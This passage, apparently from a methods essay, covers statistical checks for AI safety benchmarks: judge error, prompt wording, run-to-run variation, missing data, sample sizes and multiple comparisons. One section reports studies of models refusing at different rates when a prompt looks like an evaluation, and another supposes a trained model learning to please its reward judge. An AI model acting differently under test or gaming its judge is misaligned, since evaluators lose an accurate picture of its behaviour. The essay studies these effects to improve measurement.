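*p*(B) − *p*(A) = (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1) × (*θ*(B) − *θ*(A)).

False alarms common to both conditions cancel out in the difference, and the remaining error shrinks the measured effect without changing its direction. In the invented study, a judge that caught every real case and mislabelled 10% of harmless responses would reduce a true difference of +8.5 points to the observed +7.7.

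The reply is correct if its assumption holds, and Zhang's results give it some support. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful-response rate than GPT-4.1 under all 12 sets of instructions, but the gap ranged from 10.1 to 32.3 points, so its size was much less certain than its direction. For models with similar rates, even the direction was unstable. In 84% of Zhang's bootstrap resamples, at least two sets of instructions ranked GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders.

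The judge's errors do not cancel if it is more accurate on one set of responses than the other. This can easily happen when a condition changes the length, tone or format of the responses. Zhang cites earlier work in which small changes in output style raised a judge's miss rate for harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where a judge model ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Judged by Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points less accurate, with a bootstrap interval of −17.3 to −7.9. Fiedler measures a judge's quality on a scale where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 is one whose labels carry no information. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A second judge also ranked the two models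 in the wrong order.

Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, at −33.0 points. A method that used human labels for each model separately gave +14.9, which has the right sign but is too large, and its interval of +5.9 to +23.7 excludes the true value. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, the judge's scores still showed a significant difference of −4.6 points, even though the judge's measured quality did not differ significantly between the models. A small imbalance in the judge's errors can therefore change the result of a close comparison even when the diagnostics look acceptable.

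Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when either is poor or differs between models. In a study of two conditions, people should label a random sample of responses from each, preferably without knowing which condition produced each response.

In the invented study, this check would be most useful on source Y, where the judged rate rose from 20% to 50%. If the judge caught every real case and mislabelled 10% of harmless responses under A, the true rate in Y under A would be 11%. For B to have no effect, the judge would have to mislabel 44% of Y's harmless responses under B. An error rate that high would be less surprising if Y consisted of copyright requests. In Zhang's experiment, the judge's wording moved the harmful-response rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright prompts and by at most 5.4 points in any other category.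 The breakdown correctly locates the effect in Y, but it can't show whether the model's behaviour or the judge's accuracy changed.

### The wording of the prompts

A benchmark usually contains one version of each request, and the model might respond differently to another version. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues altered questions with changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. Reviewers checked a sample of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed for an answer.

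The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. In the worst case, adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered average accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Even one type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Giving every model the same wording therefore does not guarantee that the effect of wording cancels out when the models are compared.

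Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into a part between questions and a part between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These shares are upper bounds, because each version was run only once and some answers would have changed if the same version had been run again. The shares also describe individual answers, so a change in wording that makes some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right adds to this variance without moving the average score.

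The effect also depends on the type of rewording. Paraphrases written by a language model lowered most models' scores by about one point or less, although GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases may standardize the language and make questions easier. A study that used only these paraphrases could underestimate how sensitive models are to the wording of real users.

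*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found even larger effects in small models. On SST-2, a sentiment classification test, the gap between the best and worst of four wordings was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50.0 points for Mistral-7B. The bootstrap interval for Mistral's gap, 44.8 to 54.6 points, is fairly narrow, but it applies only to these four wordings. The paper states that its bootstrap does not cover other models, data sets or families of prompts for eliciting confidence.

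Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring rule. In the same audit, models were asked, in a fifth wording, to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy appeared to fall from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20%, and the bootstrap intervals for the drop excluded zero. But the scorer searched for the answer at the start of the response, where the models had begun their reasoning. Two better ways of extracting the answer recovered 94% and 103% of the drop on average.

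*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts has this kind of cause. It uses 12 templates and replaces rigid scoring rules with a language model that compares the meaning of each answer with the correct one. This removes one source of error but makes judge accuracy a problem again. Reading a sample of responses for each wording takes little effort and can catch the ARC-Challenge mistake.

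Testing many templates on every question is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced an early method for reducing the cost, called PromptEval. It tries each template on only a few questions and fits a model in which the probability of a correct answer with template *i* on question *j* is

1/(1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *βⱼ*))).

Here *θᵢ* describes how well the template works and *βⱼ* how hard the question is. The fitted model predicts results for the missing combinations of template and question, and these are used to estimate the median score and the scores with unusually good or bad templates. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, PromptEval estimated these quantities accurately for 100 templates with the computation needed to evaluate two templates in full. The estimates apply only to the 100 templates supplied, so they still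 depend on who wrote them.

*N²* (2025), a software package for filling in incomplete tables, uses the PromptEval data from 15 models and 57 tasks. It fills each gap using data from other models and tasks, whereas PromptEval treats each model and task separately. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that using a single template for all models is misleading because developers normally tune the prompt to their model. Model rankings changed after this tuning. Tuned prompts make sense when evaluating finished products, but claims about ordinary users should be tested with the wording those users would choose.

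In a simpler design for behavioural studies, the researcher writes several versions of each prompt, runs every version under both conditions, and resamples the prompts, keeping all versions of a prompt together. If the versions come from a few templates applied to every prompt, the researcher should also report the result for each template, because three templates are as small a sample as three benchmarks.

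### Variation between runs

The ordinary bootstrap covers some run-to-run variation, because randomness that is independent across responses adds to the spread between prompts and widens the interval. It misses the effects of anything that all responses in a run share, such as the temperature setting (which controls how randomly the model picks words), the model version or the software that runs the model.

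Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not receive the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) every time. Changes in opposite directions can cancel, so the overall refusal rate isn't necessarily uncertain by 18 to 28 points. The instability matters most for claims about particular prompts, such as a list of requests that a model "refuses".

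Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts still changed label across seeds, partly because the judge was inconsistent. *GYROval* describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. The completions differed because of how the server grouped requests into batches. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 were identical.

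A temperature of zero can also bias the result. If a model would answer "yes" to each of a set of yes-or-no questions 30% of the time in normal use, it would never answer "yes" at temperature zero, because it would always choose the most likely answer. *GYROval* cites a less extreme case from Miller, in which the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. A study of ordinary use should therefore use the temperature of the deployed product.

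Judges can also change their verdicts when they repeat the same judgement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often this happened on 29 questions. At a temperature of 1, the flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At a temperature of 0, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%.

The extra check is to repeat the whole evaluation, including the judging, and compare the overall results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) did this ten times for each of several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It concludes that a three-point improvement in a single run could be due to chance, and found no reduction in variation at temperature zero. In a safety study by Latif and colleagues, two runs gave results in opposite directions, which shows the value of repetition. If the claim concerns a training method, the researcher also has to repeat the training.

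### Missing responses

A response may be missing because the model ran out of space, the server failed or the judge returned an unreadable verdict. If a share *m* of the responses is missing, the full rate is

(1 − *m*) × (rate among observed responses) + *m* × (rate among missing responses).

The data contain no information about the last term. Bootstrapping the observed responses in effect assumes that the missing responses would have had the same rate. As an earlier example showed, unequal losses can even reverse a pooled comparison.

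In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the verdicts were unreadable. If a model had an observed harmful-response rate of 5% with that share of verdicts missing, its rate with every verdict readable could be anywhere from 4.8% to 9.4%, before any sampling uncertainty. Zhang tried other ways of handling these verdicts and reached the same main conclusions.

Losses can be far larger and depend on a single phrase. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked models to state their confidence as a number. On SST-2, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in 0.2% of cases with one wording and in at least 94% with each of three others. An average over the four wordings would have looked acceptable while leaving out almost all the data from one. Researchers should report the share of missing responses for each condition, source and wording, then recalculate the result twice, counting all the missing responses one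 way and then the other.

### How the prompts were chosen

Researchers sometimes keep only prompts on which a model has already shown the behaviour, because other prompts seem uninformative. Suppose a model shows the behaviour 20% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. In one run, it will show the behaviour on about 200 of them. Suppose the researcher keeps those 200, uses the first responses as condition A, and collects new responses under a condition B that has no effect. The rate will appear to fall from 100% to about 20%. The bootstrap interval will be about −86 to −74 points, and every benchmark will show a similar drop.

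Collecting fresh responses under both conditions solves this problem, but the prompts are still unfair for comparing models because they target the weaknesses of the model used to select them. A second model with the same number of weaknesses in different places would look safer. Evaluators can correct this by selecting prompts with a model outside the comparison, or by also testing a random sample of the rejected prompts.

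Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a milder form of selection in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They sort prompts into easy, medium and hard by how often OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, one of the models they test, refuses them. They balance the three groups, which should limit the distortion, and plan to repeat the sorting with other models.

Copying between benchmarks can spread one builder's choices to several sources. Larsen pooled AdvBench and HarmBench and then removed near-duplicates, which prevents double counting. But if one benchmark's builders took their topics and style from another, results on the two may agree even after every copied prompt is removed. Tracing where each benchmark's prompts came from is the only way to know how independent the sources are.

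A model may also have seen the prompts, or close copies, during training. If developers trained it to refuse those exact requests, it would refuse them more reliably than new requests of the same kind. When a study compares two conditions on one model, this exposure is the same in both, so its effect may partly cancel. The effect will not cancel between models with different training data, or when one condition is further training on similar prompts.

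Burnat and Davidson propose giving each prompt a familiarity score and checking whether the effect persists among the least familiar prompts, but they have not yet run this analysis. Newly written prompts on the same topics are a more direct test if they are about as difficult as the old ones.

### Prompts that look like tests

Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation. If all the prompts in a study look like tests, the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

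Burnat and Davidson measured this by putting the same requests in different contexts. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 requests and introduced each paraphrase in three ways: as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and neutrally as a standalone request. They collected seven responses to each version, or 840 per model. The judge did not see the introduction, so it could not influence the labels directly.

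OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation context and 47.5% in the neutral one, a difference of 11.8 points (*p* = 0.007). It refused 55.0% of the time with a supposed live user. Mistral-Small-3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B instead refused 9 to 20 points less in the evaluation context than with a supposed live user. Because the direction differs between models, no standard correction could convert benchmark results into predictions about ordinary use, and the effect would not cancel in a comparison of OLMo with Llama.

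This evidence is preliminary. The study had only 20 requests, and one of them produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful responses. Most of the differences between OLMo and the other models were also no longer significant when Burnat and Davidson relabelled the responses with Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe content. OLMo still gave fewer harmful responses in the evaluation context than with a live user, by 3.6 points according to the first judge and 2.5 according to Llama Guard.

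The context is also explicit in the experiment, whereas real benchmarks reveal it through format and style. Devbunova found these cues hard to separate from any recognition of being tested. A researcher applying the protocol will need many more prompts. Burnat and Davidson estimate from the pilot that it would take 884 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in refusals between the evaluation and live-user contexts.

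## Deciding whether the checks are adequate, and reporting them

Whether a bootstrap interval and a breakdown by source are adequate depends on the claim they support. The table lists five common claims, from narrowest to broadest.

| Claim | What to resample | Breakdown needed | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On these prompts" | Responses, within each prompt | None | All other prompts |
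| "On prompts like these from these benchmarks" | Prompts with all their responses, within each source if the study fixed the numbers | Difference in each source, leave-one-source-out, stated weights | Other benchmarks |
| "In every benchmark tested" | Prompts, separately for each source | An interval for each source, all excluding zero | Other benchmarks; whether the effects are equally large |
| "On benchmarks of this kind" | Whole benchmarks | Effect in each benchmark, leaving out related benchmarks together | Other kinds of benchmark; habits that all the builders share |
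| "In ordinary use" | Users or conversations, from a sample of real requests | Difference for each type of request, weighted by how often users send it | Later changes in the users or the product |

Errors by the judge and the effects of wording and settings remain uncovered in every row, unless the study varies or measures them.

The first claim concerns only the model's randomness, so testing it requires several responses to each prompt. A study with one response per prompt can use the interval from resampling prompts, but that interval will be wider than necessary. The pooled interval is irrelevant to the third claim, which fails if even one source lacks a clear effect. A nonsignificant test for heterogeneity does not show that every source has a clear effect.

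For the last claim, reweighting benchmark prompts by expected use gives only a rough answer, and a sample of real requests is much better evidence. The invented study supports the second claim, provided the abstract mentions that most of the increase came from source Y. It doesn't support any of the broader claims.

### Planning the number of prompts

For a paired comparison with one response per condition, the required number of prompts depends mainly on the share *D* of prompts whose outcome changes between conditions. The variance of the per-prompt differences is *D* − *d*², where *d* is the average difference, and *d*² is usually small enough to ignore. An interval that extends *h* either side of the estimate therefore needs about

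*n* = 1.96² × *D*/*h*²

prompts. If 15% of prompts change outcome, an interval of plus or minus five points needs 3.84 × 0.15/0.05², or about 230.

However, 230 prompts would give only an even chance of detecting a true difference of five points, because the estimate would fall below five points about half the time, and the interval would then include zero. An 80% chance of detection (80% power) requires about 470 prompts. For this calculation, the formula uses 1.96 + 0.84 in place of 1.96, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

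| Aim, if 15% of prompts change outcome | Prompts per source |
|---|---|
| Interval of ±5 points in one source | 230 |
| 80% chance of detecting 5 points in one source | 470 |
| 80% chance of detecting 5 points in all of three sources | 700 |
| 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between the effects in two sources | 940 |

The third number is larger because three sources with 80% power each would all show the effect only 51% of the time. The last number is twice 470 because the difference between two independent estimates has twice the variance of either.

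A study that is too small can also exaggerate an effect, as Zhu and Wang point out. With 60 prompts and a true difference of five points, the standard error would be about five points. An estimate would have to reach nearly ten points to be significant, so a study that detected the effect would report about double its true size or more.

The value of *D* has to come from earlier data or a pilot. Latif and colleagues' published comparisons of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off imply values of about 12% to 22%. A small pilot gives only a rough value. If 15 of 100 pilot prompts change outcome, the Wilson interval for *D* is 9% to 23%, and the number of prompts needed for 80% power could be from 290 to 730. It makes sense to plan for the upper part of that range.

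When each prompt has several responses, *D* becomes the variance of the differences between each prompt's average scores. If prompts come in related groups, the required sample size must also be multiplied by the design effect. Simulation is safer for more complicated designs. Zhu and Wang use it to set the final sample size for their language study, where several comparisons share the same English results.

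*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package that computes paired tests, cluster bootstraps and corrections for multiple comparisons from a table of results for each item. Its basic sample-size formula is for unpaired comparisons, so it can greatly overestimate how many prompts a paired study needs. For detecting a rise from 17% to 22%, the formula gives about 980 prompts per condition, while a paired study with *D* at 15% needs 470. The package also has a simulation option that accounts for correlation between the models.

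### Checks chosen after seeing the data

Researchers who choose the sources, weights, exclusions, resampling unit and subgroups after seeing the results can easily arrive at a favourable analysis without intending to mislead. In the invented study, someone who wanted a null result could drop source Y as an outlier, and someone who wanted a dramatic result could focus on Y and report +30 points. That estimate is likely to be too high, because it is the largest of three. A new sample of Y-like prompts would give a fairer estimate.

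A robustness check that passes is weak evidence if the researchers would have left it out had it failed. They should therefore decide in advance which checks to run and how a failure would change the claim.

Testing many subgroups makes false alarms likely. If condition B had no effect and a researcher tested it separately at the 5% level in each of three sources, at least one test would be significant 14% of the time. For the 12 hazard categories in AILuminate, the figure would be 46%.

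Very small subgroups have the opposite problem. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so an exact McNemar test within a category can't reach the 5% level unless at least six of the ten change outcome. If 15% of prompts change outcome, an average category has only one or two that do, so the breakdown would miss most real differences between categories.

The usual remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by that number. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to at most 5%. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

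The choice between the Bonferroni and Holm corrections matters for Latif and colleagues' six comparisons of final answers. OLMo's result on SORRY-Bench (*p* = 0.0090) narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold but easily meets Holm's, which is 0.025 for the fifth of six tests. The result for Qwen3-8B meets neither threshold.

Chandrahas applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Tested alone, each of the three would have had a *p*-value between about 0.02 and 0.03, but a ranking of nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. The correction has to cover all of them, including any the researcher made but didn't report. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test on the individual answers would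 probably have left fewer gaps uncertain.

A claim that the effect appears in at least one benchmark needs a correction for multiple comparisons, but a claim that it appears in every benchmark tested does not, because it requires every test to succeed.

Zhu and Wang's protocol is an example of full prespecification. Before collecting any confirmatory results, they defined their five main hypotheses and placed them in one Holm family. They limit their conclusions to the models and languages they list, and plan to report results on public benchmarks and on their own items separately.

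If nobody fixed the analysis in advance, the next best option is to show how much the results depend on the choices made. *GYROval* does this by combining different treatments of refusals, duplicates, averages and sparsely answered items into 48 versions of its analysis. Its main conclusions hold in all of them. This check is useful only if the versions include those a critic would choose.

### A test of restored safety

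Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer without weakening its reasoning. Their method, ESPG, repeatedly creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses, and moves the model towards the better copies while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The table breaks down their comparison of the trained and original models on 200 prompts.

| Source | Prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change (points) | 95% interval |
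|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 100 | 8.3% | 4.6% | −3.6 | −5.8 to −1.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 100 | 22.6% | 15.3% | −7.4 | −11.0 to −3.9 |
| Both | 200 | 15.4% | 9.9% | −5.5 | −7.6 to −3.5 |

The result passes both checks. The pooled interval and the interval for each benchmark all exclude zero, and any weighted average of the two benchmarks' effects is a reduction of between 3.6 and 7.4 points. The two effects differ by 3.8 points with a standard error of about 2.1 (*p* = 0.07), which is not clear evidence of a real difference. The number of prompts from each benchmark varied across bootstrap resamples, although the design fixed it at 100. Stratifying by benchmark would have narrowed the pooled interval by only about 1%.

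These data are good evidence that this trained model produces fewer responses judged unsafe on prompts like those in both benchmarks. But the paper is mainly of interest for its training method, which is harder to assess for three reasons.

A claim about the method requires resampling training runs, and there was only one. Even five runs would give a fairly wide interval, with a *t* multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

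The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had also supplied the training reward, and the test used a simplified version of the same criteria. Over 300 rounds of training, the judge scored about 3,000 responses to each of the 30 training prompts. The model could have learned to produce responses that this judge accepts, in addition to learning to respond more safely. In that case, the judge's errors would not cancel in the comparison.

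SORRY-Bench's own judge, a different model, provides some reassurance. It scored the original VibeThinker-3B as complying with 38.5% of the benchmark's requests and the trained version with 19.0%. Latif and colleagues caution that the two figures may come from different settings, and they don't regard their checks with other judges as independent confirmation. Human labels would be more convincing.

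Latif and colleagues had already used the 200 prompts to test earlier versions. Two shorter training runs showed no effect on these prompts, and the researchers then increased the training to 300 rounds. Their choices may therefore suit these prompts better than new ones. This probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, which is more than five standard errors from zero, far more than a few extra attempts would normally produce by chance. But it could still make the estimate too large. Testing on new prompts would be an easy way to settle this, and the researchers list it among their next steps, along with more seeds and independent judges.

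### Heatmaps of protection by demographic group

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect some groups of people better than others. They wrote 43,961 prompts meant to trick a model into producing hate speech about one of 16 groups, and measured how often each model refused. Their heatmaps show, for each model and group, how far the refusal rate is above or below that model's average. In English, the largest models refused at least 15 points more often than average for prompts targeting Black people, and 7 to 20 points less often for prompts targeting people with physical disabilities.

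To check these patterns, they resampled the prompts for each model and group 1,000 times. In English, about 31% of the 95% intervals included zero. Yet from the same analysis they report no sign changes in any cell and conclude that every group keeps the same direction "across all bootstrap iterations".

These statements are inconsistent if they describe the same resamples. If a 95% percentile interval from 1,000 resamples includes zero, about 25 or more results must lie on each side of zero, so the sign must have changed in at least 2.5% of the resamples. This should have happened in nearly a third of the English cells.

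Brito and colleagues give no other definition of a sign change. They might have compared the sign of the original estimate with the sign of the average bootstrap result. These would almost always agree, because bootstrap results for a rate centre on the original estimate, so finding no sign changes would be no evidence of stability.

The widths of the intervals are also puzzling. With about 2,000 prompts per cell, an ordinary bootstrap interval would be about 1.2 points wide for the smallest Qwen model, which refuses 2% of prompts on average, and about 3.2 points wide for the largest, which refuses 16%. The reported English widths average 4.3 points and never exceed 4.7. The intervals may therefore come from a different calculation, and some may be too wide. The published data and a short description of the calculation would let readers check.

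None of this casts doubt on the largest differences, because a gap of 15 points is far outside an interval that extends about two points either side. About 69% of the English intervals exclude zero, compared with roughly 5% expected if groups didn't matter, so correcting for the many comparisons would not remove the overall pattern. But the analysis doesn't support a claim about the direction of the difference in every cell.

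The bootstrap also can't show that the group itself causes the difference. Brito and colleagues built the prompts from 2,000 separate hateful statements about each group, so the prompts for two groups differ in more than the group's name. Statements about disability may be subtler or harder to recognize. Using the same statements with only the group changed would allow a paired comparison, at least for statements that make sense for both groups.

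Reporting the gaps between groups separately for each type of attack would also show whether the gaps depend on a few types. Average refusal rates varied by type, from about 39% for attacks that disguise the request to 7% for those that present it as a logical exercise.

### A benchmark of cultural values

*GYROval* measures which of two legitimate courses of action a model prefers in each of 225 scenarios. It then ranks 20 models and checks whether the ranking stays similar when the theme or the model's role in the scenario changes. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

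The bootstrap resamples scenarios separately within each theme or role, which suits a design that deliberately includes every combination of theme, role and value. However, the themes and roles all belong to one benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts reviewed them, so even if the ranking were the same in every theme, another team's scenarios might produce a different one.

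The methods section correctly states that the intervals do not cover changes in the wording of the prompts, because the study never reworded them. The discussion then wrongly describes the procedure as robust to "incidental variations in prompt formulation". Changing the role or language alters the prompt, but it is not the same as expressing the same scenario in other words.

The order of the answers was also fixed. Among the 141 scenarios that a simple text analysis could classify, the secular or "emancipative" option (the one counted in the score) came second in 129. A model that slightly favoured second options would score higher on nearly every theme and in every role, and the bootstrap would not reveal it. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the surviving records don't include its size or the models tested. Rerunning the scenarios with the options reversed would resolve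 this.

*GYROval* also shows why the choice of resampling unit comes before any correction for multiple comparisons, which cannot correct an inflated sample size. It compared English and Russian answers for 11 models on two value scales, making 22 tests. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 differences remained significant when the analysis treated each response as independent, but none did when it treated each scenario as one observation. Treating each scenario as one observation is right here because, at temperature zero, a model's 30 or 50 responses to a scenario were nearly always identical.

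This result is only weak evidence that language has no effect. Each test used only 112 scenarios, whereas Miller's calculations, which *GYROval* cites, suggest that detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,000 items. Ten of the 11 models moved in the same direction on one of the scales, so a small effect remains plausible.

Bootstrap intervals can also be misleading. *GYROval* measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For themes on one scale, *W* was 0.65, but its bootstrap interval, 0.45 to 0.63, excluded that estimate. Resampling adds noise to each model's scores, which shuffles the rankings and usually lowers *W*. The paper reports this and advises against treating the upper ends of the intervals as limits. Comparing the average bootstrap result with the original estimate is a simple way to detect the problem in any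 study.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to identify the claim and to repeat both checks under other reasonable choices. A good report includes:

- The target population, described specifically enough for someone else to draw new prompts from it.
- The weights given to the sources, the reason for them, and the result under at least one alternative.
- The resampling unit, whether the bootstrap was stratified, and how many resamples it used.
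- The number of prompts, sources and responses per prompt, and any groups of related prompts.
- A table with each source's number of prompts, both rates, the difference and its interval. For paired results, the number of prompts that changed in each direction lets readers run their own tests.
- Every exclusion and missing response, by condition and source. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, 17.6% of GPT-5.5's results on AILuminate were blocked or empty responses that counted as safe. Its unsafe rate was 2.5% with them and 3.0% without.
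- Everything the study held fixed, including the judge and its instructions, the wording and order of options, the model version, the temperature and the training run.
- Which analyses the researchers planned in advance, and how many others they tried.

The abstract should include the most important of these details. For the invented study, it could read: "On 300 prompts from three benchmarks, condition B raised the judged rate by 7.7 points (95% interval 3.2 to 12.2), mainly because of a 30-point increase on benchmark Y."
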